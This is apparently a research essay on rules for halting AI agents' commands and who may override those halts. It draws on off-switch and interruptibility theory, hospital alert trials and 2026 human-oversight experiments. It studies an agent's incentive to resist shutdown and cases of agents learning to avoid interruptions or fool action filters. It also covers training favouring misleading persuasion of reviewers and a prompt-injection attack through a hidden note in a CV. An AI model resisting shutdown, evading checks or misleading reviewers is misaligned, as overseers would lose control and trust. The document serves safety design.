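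The game also allows for human error. If the person releases harmless actions with probability *b* and harmful ones with probability *h*, the advantage of asking becomes the smaller of two amounts:

*(1 − q)bD − qhL* and *q(1 − h)L − (1 − q)(1 − b)D*

The left expression is positive when an override beats a non-overridable halt, ignoring the cost of review. The right expression is positive when an override beats having no halt. For the free override in the worked example, both are positive only when *L/D* is between about 1.8 and 5.3.

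Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general result for a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ²*. The advantage of waiting is

*Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)*

Here *π* is the probability that the human allows the action, and *E[π′]* is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action becomes more valuable. *Pr(C)* is the probability that the human goes against the robot's best guess. Asking the human is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and the human's answers track the action's real value. It is harmful when the robot is fairly sure and the human's answers are close to random. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

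Their model of human error is more optimistic than the evidence on careless approvals supports. It assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake and are always more likely to stop a harmful action than to allow it. This means *h* could never exceed 50%, which rules out the 86.4% in the worked example. But people who approve commands without reading them don't become more careful when a command is dangerous. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

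A machine also has to be uncertain before it can tell when to ask a human. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty about the human's preferences won't defer to a human who makes mistakes. If communicating with the human carries a penalty, it won't defer to a rational human either. In 1,000 simulated decisions, a robot that used a single best estimate never deferred, while three versions that estimated their own uncertainty sometimes did. A check that outputs only "block" or "allow" provides no estimate of its uncertainty, so its designer has to decide in advance which blocks a person may review.

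The person and the machine may also have different information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with perfect knowledge of the human's wishes could still choose a disastrous action if it lacked a fact the human had. This is the best argument for an override in the database case, because only the developer knows that the customers have moved. But Garber and colleagues object, as Benavoli and colleagues report, that differing beliefs also undermine the game's guarantees. The developer may be wrong about the customers, and a machine with better information would then have good reason not to defer.

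### Rules that no benefit can outweigh

Designers sometimes want a halt to hold whatever the consequences. The cost formula can't quite represent this, because for any finite *L*, some value of *D* outweighs it. Benavoli and colleagues study this problem for shutdown commands. They start from a dilemma that the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved: an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown, and an agent that discriminates enough between outcomes to be useful will often have that preference.

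Benavoli and colleagues show that a bonus for obeying makes an agent obey if the bonus depends on what the human has ordered and exceeds the largest possible gain from disobeying. Suppose the bonus is 1,000 points and each task is worth 10. An agent that could earn 500 points by ignoring the command and finishing 50 more tasks would obey, but one that could earn 2,000 points by finishing 200 more would disobey.

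If the number of tasks has no limit, no finite bonus is always large enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 10 is no larger than infinity plus 5, so the agent could no longer rank a good way of doing its task above a bad one.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose lexical priority. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the command, and considers task value only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match. This violates the continuity assumption of standard utility theory, which implies that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking for some benefit. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent can still make decisions without that assumption.

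A large finite penalty is enough to express "never permissible" on an ordinary utility scale whenever the possible gains have an upper limit, as they do for most halts. The paper's argument is therefore narrower than Perez's description of it as a proof that such a scale cannot express this. At the *q* of the worked example, a designer needs a ratio of about 9, not an infinite loss, to justify a non-overridable halt.

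Lexical priority has a serious problem with risk. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never kill and is told to drive out for coffee. Every car journey carries some chance of a fatal accident, so the robot can't go. An agent that must never lose customer data would have the same problem, since almost any command on a live server carries a tiny risk of losing some.

They answer that a shutdown command is much clearer than a moral rule. A system either receives the signal to stop or doesn't, whereas a rule like "never kill" depends on uncertain consequences. Similarly, a server can reliably block a halted deletion, but it can't guarantee that data will never be lost. The answer also depends on there being a safe state to stop in. Benavoli and colleagues note that shutting off an autopilot is acceptable because a qualified pilot is there to take over. A half-finished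 database migration may have no equivalent fallback.

Even with a clear signal and a safe state, lexical priority does nothing about false stops, because the agent must obey the check no matter how much harm that does when the check is wrong. A designer who adopts it has to be confident that *(1 − q)D* will stay small.

### Agents that learn from being halted

The cost formula also treats the agent's behaviour as fixed. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts that behaviour to earn more reward, so halts during training can change what the agent learns. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) defines the aim as an agent that doesn't learn from being interrupted to avoid future interruptions.

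Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, use a warehouse robot to show how interruptions can teach a system unintended behavior. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring walking time, going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. Interruptions in their model can also be automatic, for example when a system detects that a robot is close to a cliff.

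Whether an agent learns to avoid interruptions depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates an action's value from its immediate reward plus the value of the best action available next, even if an interruption then forces a different one. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced stops lower its estimates for the actions that lead to them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They modify Sarsa to learn from the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption.

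The proof requires strong conditions: the reward function must be correct, the agent must keep trying every action in every situation, and interruptions must leave it enough opportunity to do so. A check that halted every production deletion from the first day of training would violate the last condition. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether their result extends to algorithms that search directly for a good policy. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists one such method, policy gradient, among those that are not safely interruptible without modification. Developers widely use policy-gradient methods to train language models, so the proof offers little reassurance about current agents.

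*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) traces the difference to the exact objective the algorithm optimises. An algorithm that simply looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward takes the halts into account and can gain by avoiding them. The agent might steer towards situations with less oversight, or choose actions that don't trigger the check. The paper mentions earlier work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions. A classifier that halts commands is the same sort of filter.

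Overrides could make this worse. If developers reward an agent for finished tasks and some tasks depend on a person releasing a halt, training will favour whatever persuades people to release it. A clear, honest explanation might do that, but so might a misleading one, and *h* would then rise over time. This is an inference from the models, which don't include a person who can release a halt. Developers could reduce the risk by leaving released actions out of the reward, although Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes from the training data can itself introduce bias.

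Langlois and Everitt prove that an agent that ignores halts behaves as if all its chosen actions ran unchanged. It will therefore keep proposing the deletion that the check keeps blocking, and a tired reviewer may eventually approve it. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot treats a stop as evidence that the action was bad. Ideally, an agent would learn from a correct halt that the user doesn't want the action, without learning how to avoid the check. Neither model shows how to train such an agent.

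### Binding oneself in advance

In the cost formula, people make mistakes at a fixed rate, but the case for precommitment (deliberately limiting one's own later choices) is strongest when people can predict that they will judge badly at a particular moment. The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses knows that the Sirens' song will make him steer towards the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his later orders.

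A deadline can have a similar effect on a developer. Suppose that a wrong deletion is 20 times as bad as a false stop. A calm developer should then release a halted command only if the chance that it is harmful is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. At three in the morning, with a customer waiting, the delay may feel five times as bad as it really is, and the developer would release any command with a risk below 20%. If 17% of halted commands are harmful and the developer knows nothing else about this one, they would keep the block when calm and release it under pressure. A developer who expects this has good reason to choose a non-overridable halt beforehand.

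An override can also hurt by exposing the operator to pressure. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who demonstrably cannot make a concession is in a stronger position, because the other side gains nothing by pressing for it. Similarly, an impatient manager, an attacker or a persuasive agent has little reason to press an operator who cannot release a halt. This works only if they can see the commitment and believe it. If everyone knows that an administrator will change the rule after a chat message, they will press the administrator instead.

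The main objection to both arguments is that people also learn things between making a rule and having to apply it. Ulysses could bind himself safely because he knew what the Sirens would do and expected no useful news during the song. The developer may have learned since last week that the volume is obsolete, and a halt they can't override would keep them from acting on it. Precommitment is therefore most useful when pressure is likely to distort the decision and new facts are unlikely to change it.

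A designer can also bind people for a limited time. Ulysses asked his crew to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens, and AWS's compliance lock ends with its retention period. Or the system can accept a release at once but carry it out the next morning, which gives a tired developer time to reconsider. This delay suits a deletion, which can wait, but not a half-finished migration.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster qualified his earlier argument by pointing out that many supposed acts of self-binding really bind other people. Most non-overridable halts in companies are like this, because an administrator sets the rule and developers lose the time. The formula doesn't reflect this difference, because it adds *L* and *D* as if the same person bore both. An administrator whom the company would blame for a lost database, but not for a week of delays, will choose a stricter rule than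 the formula supports. A developer with a deadline who won't be blamed for the loss will want a looser one.

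## Randomised trials of blocking alerts and required reasons in hospitals

For most of the rules, the numbers of harmful and harmless actions that people release in the worked example are assumptions. Hospitals have tested some of these rules in randomised trials of prescribing software, which can hold a clinician's order much as a check holds an agent's command. Like the developer with the obsolete database, the clinician may have information that the software lacks.

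Such software makes trials fairly easy to run because it can show an alert to half of the clinicians, silently log when the other half would have seen one, and record what everyone orders next. It is also widespread. AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US government's healthcare research agency, reports that the share of non-federal acute-care hospitals with certified electronic records rose from 59% to 97% between 2013 and 2014.

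### What medical authors mean by a hard stop

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either blocks an action with no override or lets the clinician proceed only if a third party overrides it.

Other papers define soft and hard stops differently. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* calls an alert a soft stop if the clinician can continue after giving a reason. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any alert that the prescriber must answer before continuing, so an alert that requires a reason could be a soft stop in the first paper and a hard stop in the second. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* distinguishes hard stops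 that interrupt the clinician from those that restrict what the clinician can order.

| Medical term | What the clinician can do | Corresponding release rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passive alert | Continue without responding | None, since nothing halts the order |
| Soft stop | Close the alert or, in some papers, enter a reason | Free or justified override |
| Nearly hard stop | Phone the pharmacy, or enter the one accepted reason | Mostly second-person override |
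| Hard stop with outside release | Ask a pharmacist or specialist to release the order | Second-person override |
| Hard stop without release | Choose a different treatment | Non-overridable halt |

### A nearly hard stop on two drugs

The best-known trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial at the University of Pennsylvania, called this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Pharmacists at its main hospital already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some kept ordering the combination.

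*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the stricter rule that the team tested from August 2006. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians (1,971 in the 2011 summary), mostly resident physicians, at two hospitals to either the usual phone calls or an alert that blocked the order.

Clinicians could override the alert by phoning the pharmacy, which makes the design mainly a second-person override. They could also override it by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, an infection that mostly affects people with weakened immune systems. This was a justified override with only one acceptable reason, and clinicians used it for only seven alerts.

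The alert appeared 194 times. In the control group, the software logged 148 occasions when it would have appeared. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of the 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of the 148 control occasions (13.5%).

Before adjustment, clinicians reordered after 42.8% of alerts, compared with 86.5% in the control group, so the alert roughly halved reordering. After adjustment for the type of clinician and for repeated alerts to the same person, the odds ratio for reordering was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). This is an 88% reduction in the odds of reordering, not in its probability, although Strom and Schinnar describe it as an 88% lower likelihood. The alert's effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the two groups still differed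 at the end.

The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial early because the alert had interfered with the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The board had originally questioned the trial because it was so confident in the alert that withholding it from a control group seemed unethical.

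The alerts in the intervention group involved 52 patients, so the delays affected about one in thirteen (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 18%). That is a high rate of consequential false stops, especially as clinicians could release the halt with a phone call. The wording of the message may have contributed. It told clinicians who urgently needed to prescribe the antibiotic to contact the pharmacy, but its only instruction to those ordering warfarin was to discontinue the antibiotic, which did not suit patients who needed both drugs.

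Even a halt that somebody can release may do harm if nobody notices it is unresolved. A designer could reduce this risk by having the system contact a second person whenever a halted action has waited too long.

The trial's main outcome also doesn't show whether an order should have been stopped. It counted a response as "desired" if a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed, or reordered it after eleven minutes. The alert lowered the share of orders that clinicians released, but the researchers did not sort those orders into harmful and needed ones, so the result gives neither *h* nor *b* in the cost formula. The researchers also did not measure how many bleeds the alert prevented, and Strom and Schinnar consider it unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

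After the trial, the hospitals continued the pharmacists' phone calls. Penn Medicine reported that about 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, which is sometimes justified, for instance in patients with HIV. Strom said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously". His example was a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. In such a case *q* is close to one and *D* is small, so a strict rule does little harm.

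### A required reason that changed nothing

The same team tested a justified override in a companion trial. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) covered orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, another combination that can cause bleeding. More than 1,800 clinicians took part. The control group received a standard warning in a message box. The intervention group received an alert with a prompt for a "reason for override", according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*.

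Clinicians dropped the order after 114 of the 464 alerts that required a response (25%) and after 154 of the 560 standard warnings (28%). The adjusted odds ratio for going ahead with the order when a response was required was 1.22 (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). The trial found no benefit from requiring a response, but it could not rule out a reduction of up to about 30% in the odds of going ahead.

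This matters for the worked example, which assumed that requiring a reason would more than halve wrong releases. If people release the same actions whether or not they have to give a reason, a justified override takes longer than a free one and makes the log more informative, but it does not stop any more harmful actions.

### A required reason that colleagues can read

A later trial, in which the clinician's reason became part of the patient's record, had a much better result. It covered antibiotic prescribing for colds, acute bronchitis and influenza, which antibiotics do not cure. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the trial's published protocol, argues that educating clinicians may achieve little if they already know the guidelines. On this view, a warning that repeats a guideline may also achieve little, and clinicians need a motive to follow the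 guideline.

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to receive none, one, two or all three of the following interventions for 18 months:

- **Suggested alternatives:** the software offered treatments other than antibiotics.
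- **Accountable justification:** the software asked the clinician to explain the antibiotic prescription in their own words.
- **Peer comparison:** clinicians received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed the fewest unnecessary antibiotics.

The justification appeared in the patient's record, where colleagues could read it. Clinicians could leave the box empty and still prescribe the antibiotic, but the record would then show "no justification given". Clinicians who cancelled the antibiotic did not have to write anything.

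In practices with accountable justification, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%. All clinicians had received training on the guidelines, and they may also have prescribed more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. The fall was 7.0 percentage points larger with accountable justification (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

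An earlier pilot shows why the control group is essential. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that the rate across the whole pilot fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but that none of the three interventions was significantly linked to the fall. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* gives the pilot's odds ratio as 0.98, with a confidence interval of 0.42 to 2.29. The pilot was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction, so it doesn't contradict the main trial.

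The two trials are consistent with the idea that a required reason works if colleagues can read it and fails otherwise, but they can't prove it because they differed in several other ways. The control group in the painkiller trial already received a warning, so that trial measured only the added effect of requiring a response. Clinicians may also have had better reasons for combining warfarin with a painkiller than for treating a cold with antibiotics. A direct test would give everyone the same prompt and vary only who could read the answer.

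Peer comparison emails lowered prescribing by 5.2 percentage points more than in the control practices (confidence interval 1.6 to 6.9), without halting anything. This interval overlaps heavily with the one for required reasons, so the trial doesn't show that requiring a reason works better than sending the emails. A company could copy either method for AI agents, by attaching the developer's reason for an override to the change that colleagues review, or by regularly showing developers how their overrides compare with their peers'. The comparison would need to separate good overrides from bad ones, or it would also discourage developers from correcting false stops.

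### After the prompts stopped

The researchers stopped the interventions after 18 months and kept recording prescriptions for another year. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) summarises the results. The follow-up analysis starts from slightly different rates than the original, so the table shows both.

| Practices | Start of the trial | Month 18, original analysis | End of the interventions, follow-up analysis | 12 months later |
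|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The gap between accountable justification and the control practices shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 within a year, a loss of about four fifths. Peer comparison kept more of its advantage, with its gap falling from 9.4 points to 5.5 over the same period. According to Fierce Healthcare, the researchers suggested that the emails may have made careful prescribing part of clinicians' professional self-image.

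The prompt's effect is better measured against the control practices than against rates at the start of the trial, because the control practices improved too. The Hospitalist, reporting on a conference talk about the same follow-up, described the effects as durable. That is true compared with the start of the trial, since every group ended up prescribing far fewer unnecessary antibiotics.

Prescribing also partly rose again after another antibiotic programme, which combined education with feedback on colleagues' prescribing and involved no halt. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers 260,900 visits to 29 practices. The prescribing rate was 35.2% before the programme, 23.0% during it and 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback ended, so about half of the improvement remained. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

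These results suggest that a company using AI agents should not expect a few months of requiring reasons for overrides to change its developers' habits permanently. If it later drops the requirement to save time, their earlier habits may largely return.

### Hard stops compared with soft stops

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Of the studies that measured health outcomes, 79% reported an improvement, as did 88% of those that measured only processes, such as whether clinicians ordered the right test. Hard stops did better than soft ones in three of the four studies that compared them directly.

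Three out of four is weak evidence for a general rule. A stricter halt will usually block more of the orders it targets, so a study that measures only those orders favours it. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes than failures. The definition of a hard stop includes both halts that a second person can override and halts that nobody can, so the comparison can't show which of the two a designer should choose.

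Only eleven of the 32 studies reported on unintended consequences. These included delays to care, more frequent alerts, and clinicians avoiding the part of the software that contained the hard stop. Bypassing the hard stop in this way can cancel a strict rule's advantage, and a study that counts only orders inside the software could miss this effect.

Studies in which users had a good experience tended to involve clinicians heavily in the design and to revise the alerts repeatedly. Clinicians probably accepted one hard stop because it appeared so rarely, according to the review, as quoted by TechTarget. This supports reserving strict halts for a short list of actions. Everyday alerts are often far less selective, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

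### Later evidence

*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a more recent randomised pilot of alerts for errors in prescribing a newer class of blood thinners. The pilot ran from August 2022 to April 2023 and produced 243 alerts for 134 prescribers. About 34% of the alerts led to a changed prescription, but that figure alone does not show how many prescribers would have corrected the error anyway. The pilot is more informative about false stops. Incomplete patient data caused 16 of the 243 alerts (6.6%), and the team found and fixed two other faults in the alerts' design or operation.

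Reviews of alerts reach mixed conclusions. AHRQ summarises a 2017 review in which 17 of 23 studies of interruptive hospital alerts found a significant benefit. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* reports favourable results in only 12 of 28 studies of alerts against unnecessary tests and treatments. The gap may exist because clinicians accept more readily that a drug combination is dangerous than that a test is wasteful, or because the reviews included different kinds of studies.

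*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomised trials on children's antibiotics, adds some evidence that accountability helps. Programmes that combined accountability with feedback on performance reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than digital tools alone. Most of the trials had a low to moderate risk of bias, and the pattern remained among the higher-quality trials.

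The harms are still poorly measured. AHRQ found moderate evidence that decision-support software reduces medication errors and weaker evidence that it prevents injuries from drugs. The reviewers could not easily estimate the net benefit, because researchers had generally measured benefits and harms in different studies. The trial of the nearly hard stop is unusually informative, even though it ended early, because the team looked for both the intended effect and side effects.

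### From clinicians' orders to agents' commands

None of these trials was large enough to compare how release rules affect the risk of rare disasters. If one halt in 1,000 ended in serious harm, a trial with 194 halts would have only an 18% chance of including even one such case. Showing reliably that a stricter rule halves that rate would require about 47,000 halts under each rule, which would take about 120 years to collect at the pace of the Pennsylvania trial.

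Developers of AI agents could collect 94,000 halts much faster. At auto mode's published error rates, and with one harmful command in 1,000, that would take roughly 20 million commands, which a widely used product may well generate. A developer could randomly assign users to different rules for releasing halts and measure the harm directly. For the most dangerous commands, the developer would need a safeguard such as an undo window, because a trial that allowed some users to lose their databases would be hard to justify.

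These trials provide less evidence about how people get used to halts. The interventions lasted at most about a year and a half, and in the nearly-hard-stop trial each clinician who triggered an alert did so only three or four times on average. A developer who works with agents all day may see that many halts in an afternoon. The decline after three months suggests that a halt can lose some of its effect even when people rarely encounter it, but it doesn't show how quickly developers would get used to one.

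Clinicians also know more about the halted action than developers do. A clinician wrote the halted order, has usually seen the patient and can say what the drug is for, whereas a developer did not write the agent's command and may first learn of it from the halt message. Developers may therefore find it harder to recognise a false stop, but they may also find it easier to refuse the command, since refusing doesn't mean admitting a mistake of their own. The hospital trials can't show which effect is stronger.

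A drug order also stays stopped until a person acts, but a halted agent may continue working on its own. A researcher who used the ten-minute measure could therefore record a success even if the agent deleted the volume by another route. A trial of halts on agents would have to check whether the data still exist at the end of the session and whether the developer's task was completed.

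## Experiments on people judging alarms and agent commands

The hospital trials gave no values for *h* and *b* in the cost formula. But experimenters who plant the dangers know which alarms are correct, so they can count how often people release harmful actions (*h*) and harmless ones (*b*). Psychologists have run such experiments with ordinary alarms for decades, and in 2026 several teams ran them with people supervising AI agents.

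### The cry-wolf effect

People who experience many false alarms respond to later ones more slowly or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. False alarms are common partly because, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, engineers usually set alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible.

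*Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995) describes an experiment in which 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered roughly a quarter of all alarms. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

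Matching works badly for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true, a student who answers a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while one who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. Answering every alarm is better still if a missed danger is harmful enough. In the worked example, where about 17% of halted commands are harmful, a developer who matched this way would release 83% of the harmful commands and 83% of the harmless ones, so *b* would equal *h* and the override would have no value.

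Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested whether people do better when they can check an alarm. In four experiments, 256 participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while also working on other tasks. The researchers varied how often faults occurred so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were correct, depending on the group.

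In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. When half or fewer of the alarms were correct, most participants left many unanswered (the cry-wolf effect). In the second, participants could compare each alarm with the raw data, although this took time away from another task, and the effect shrank greatly. The effort a check took did not affect this improvement, but the workload from other tasks did. A developer who sees only "destructive command blocked" is in the first group's position, but being able to look up the volume's name and the time of its last booking would put them in the second's.

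The effect does not appear in every experiment. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored warnings whether or not the system was reliable, and the paper cites driving-simulator studies in which people complied about equally at different false-alarm rates. A small study of patient monitors, *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, fits the usual pattern better. Fifteen care providers worked with default alarm limits and fifteen with limits adjusted to the patient's condition. The second group had fewer alarms and a higher response rate.

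A halt also differs from an alarm in that it keeps the command blocked even if people ignore it, whereas ignoring an alarm lets the danger continue. The cry-wolf effect therefore makes a halt unsafe only if the person releases it out of habit. A developer who wants to finish a task has a reason to release it.

### Anthropic's test with a planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment, where they approved an agent's commands as they worked. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

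The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 16%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
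| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught, but 5% of those it missed. If testers could instead have overridden the classifier and had made the same choices, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have been blocked.

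Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic does not say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt or how many testers saw it late, so part of the drop could come from differences between people with short and long sessions.

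If people also tire in this way when deciding whether to release halted commands, a more sensitive check can end up stopping fewer dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many actions they have already reviewed. It is explicitly not a study of humans, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation. In the earlier example of 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, the classifier's two stages together halt about 48 commands, eight of them dangerous. A reviewer who keeps 17% of the dangerous ones blocked stops an average of 1.4 of the eight. The first stage alone halts about 858 commands, nine of them dangerous, but the reviewer sees most of these after the fiftieth prompt and stops an average of only about 0.5 of the nine.

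Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that the classifier could replace approval prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a database. The comparison also does not include false stops for either side, so a tester or classifier that stopped every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic measured the classifier's false stops on different commands, and it does not report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

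Anthropic's usage data suggest that people can be more critical when they are asked to approve something other than a single command. According to the company's August 2026 figures, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The gap does not measure vigilance, because a user may reject a plan if they prefer another approach, but it does show that users who readily approve single commands are willing to reject something they have reason to read.

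The testers saw prompts that were nearly all harmless, without any message that a check had flagged the dangerous one. If one prompt in fifty is dangerous, a person has far less reason to look closely than a developer who sees a rare halt with a one-in-six chance of being correct. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against asking people to approve everything, but much weaker evidence against letting them override selective halts. The 86.4% in the worked example may well be too high for selective halts.

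### When a check has already flagged the action

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to testing a selective halt. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

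One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven excessive ones. The second group approved 46.1% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% in the first group. Yan did not test this difference, and it is small enough to be chance. Still, people who were spared the eight harmless prompts were not noticeably more careful.

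Yan's figures also imply that the second group approved the three necessary actions the model sent them about 89% of the time, which gives values for both *h* and *b* from the same people. If these values replace the ones assumed for the free override in the worked example, and the burden of reviewing is ignored, the override does better than either blocking or running every halted action when *L/D* is between about 1 and 9. With the 86.4% from Anthropic's testers, that range was only 1.8 to 5.3.

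Yan's prompts differed from real halts in several ways. Seven of the ten flagged actions were excessive, so excessive actions were common. The prompts described each action neutrally, in the same words as in the first group, and didn't say why the model had stopped it. The study took about eleven minutes, which is too short for much fatigue. "Excessive" actions were not always harmful. Most people approved one such action, a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, and excluding that call lowers the approval rates to about 40% and 32%.

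A third group of 35 people wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They could have blocked actions in advance, but they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When they were later asked about an excessive action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. That rate covers only people who had chosen "ask" for that kind of action, so Yan cannot say whether writing the rules made them more permissive. The rules they chose suggest that many people will not set a halt they cannot override, even if they would benefit from one.

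Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, tested a dialog that interrupts the user when an agent's output looks suspicious. Their 303 participants worked with agents that an attacker had compromised, for example through a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. Afterwards, 25.0% of those given the dialog reported that something had seemed unusual or that they were unsure, compared with 20.0% of those who saw a small reminder beside every answer and 8.6% of those who saw a single notice at the start.

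The difference between the dialog and the reminder may be due to chance. Li and colleagues give the group sizes as about 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. With groups of 60, the difference is three people. They also measured only whether people noticed a problem, not whether they let the action go ahead.

The results varied greatly between tasks, in a way that supports Manzey and colleagues' finding about checking. When people could easily verify the agent's work, as with a web search, the share who noticed something rose from 9.8% with the single notice to 50% with the dialog. For email, where verification took detailed work, it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. Among participants with the dialog, IT and coding professionals did no better than the others (22.2% noticed a problem, compared with 26.5%), although these groups were small.

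Neither Yan's nor Li's experiment reproduces weeks of real work in which a developer sees a few correct halts. Their results suggest that a selective halt improves people's decisions less than one would expect from its rarity alone, and that the content of the message matters a great deal.

### Telling people what a command would do

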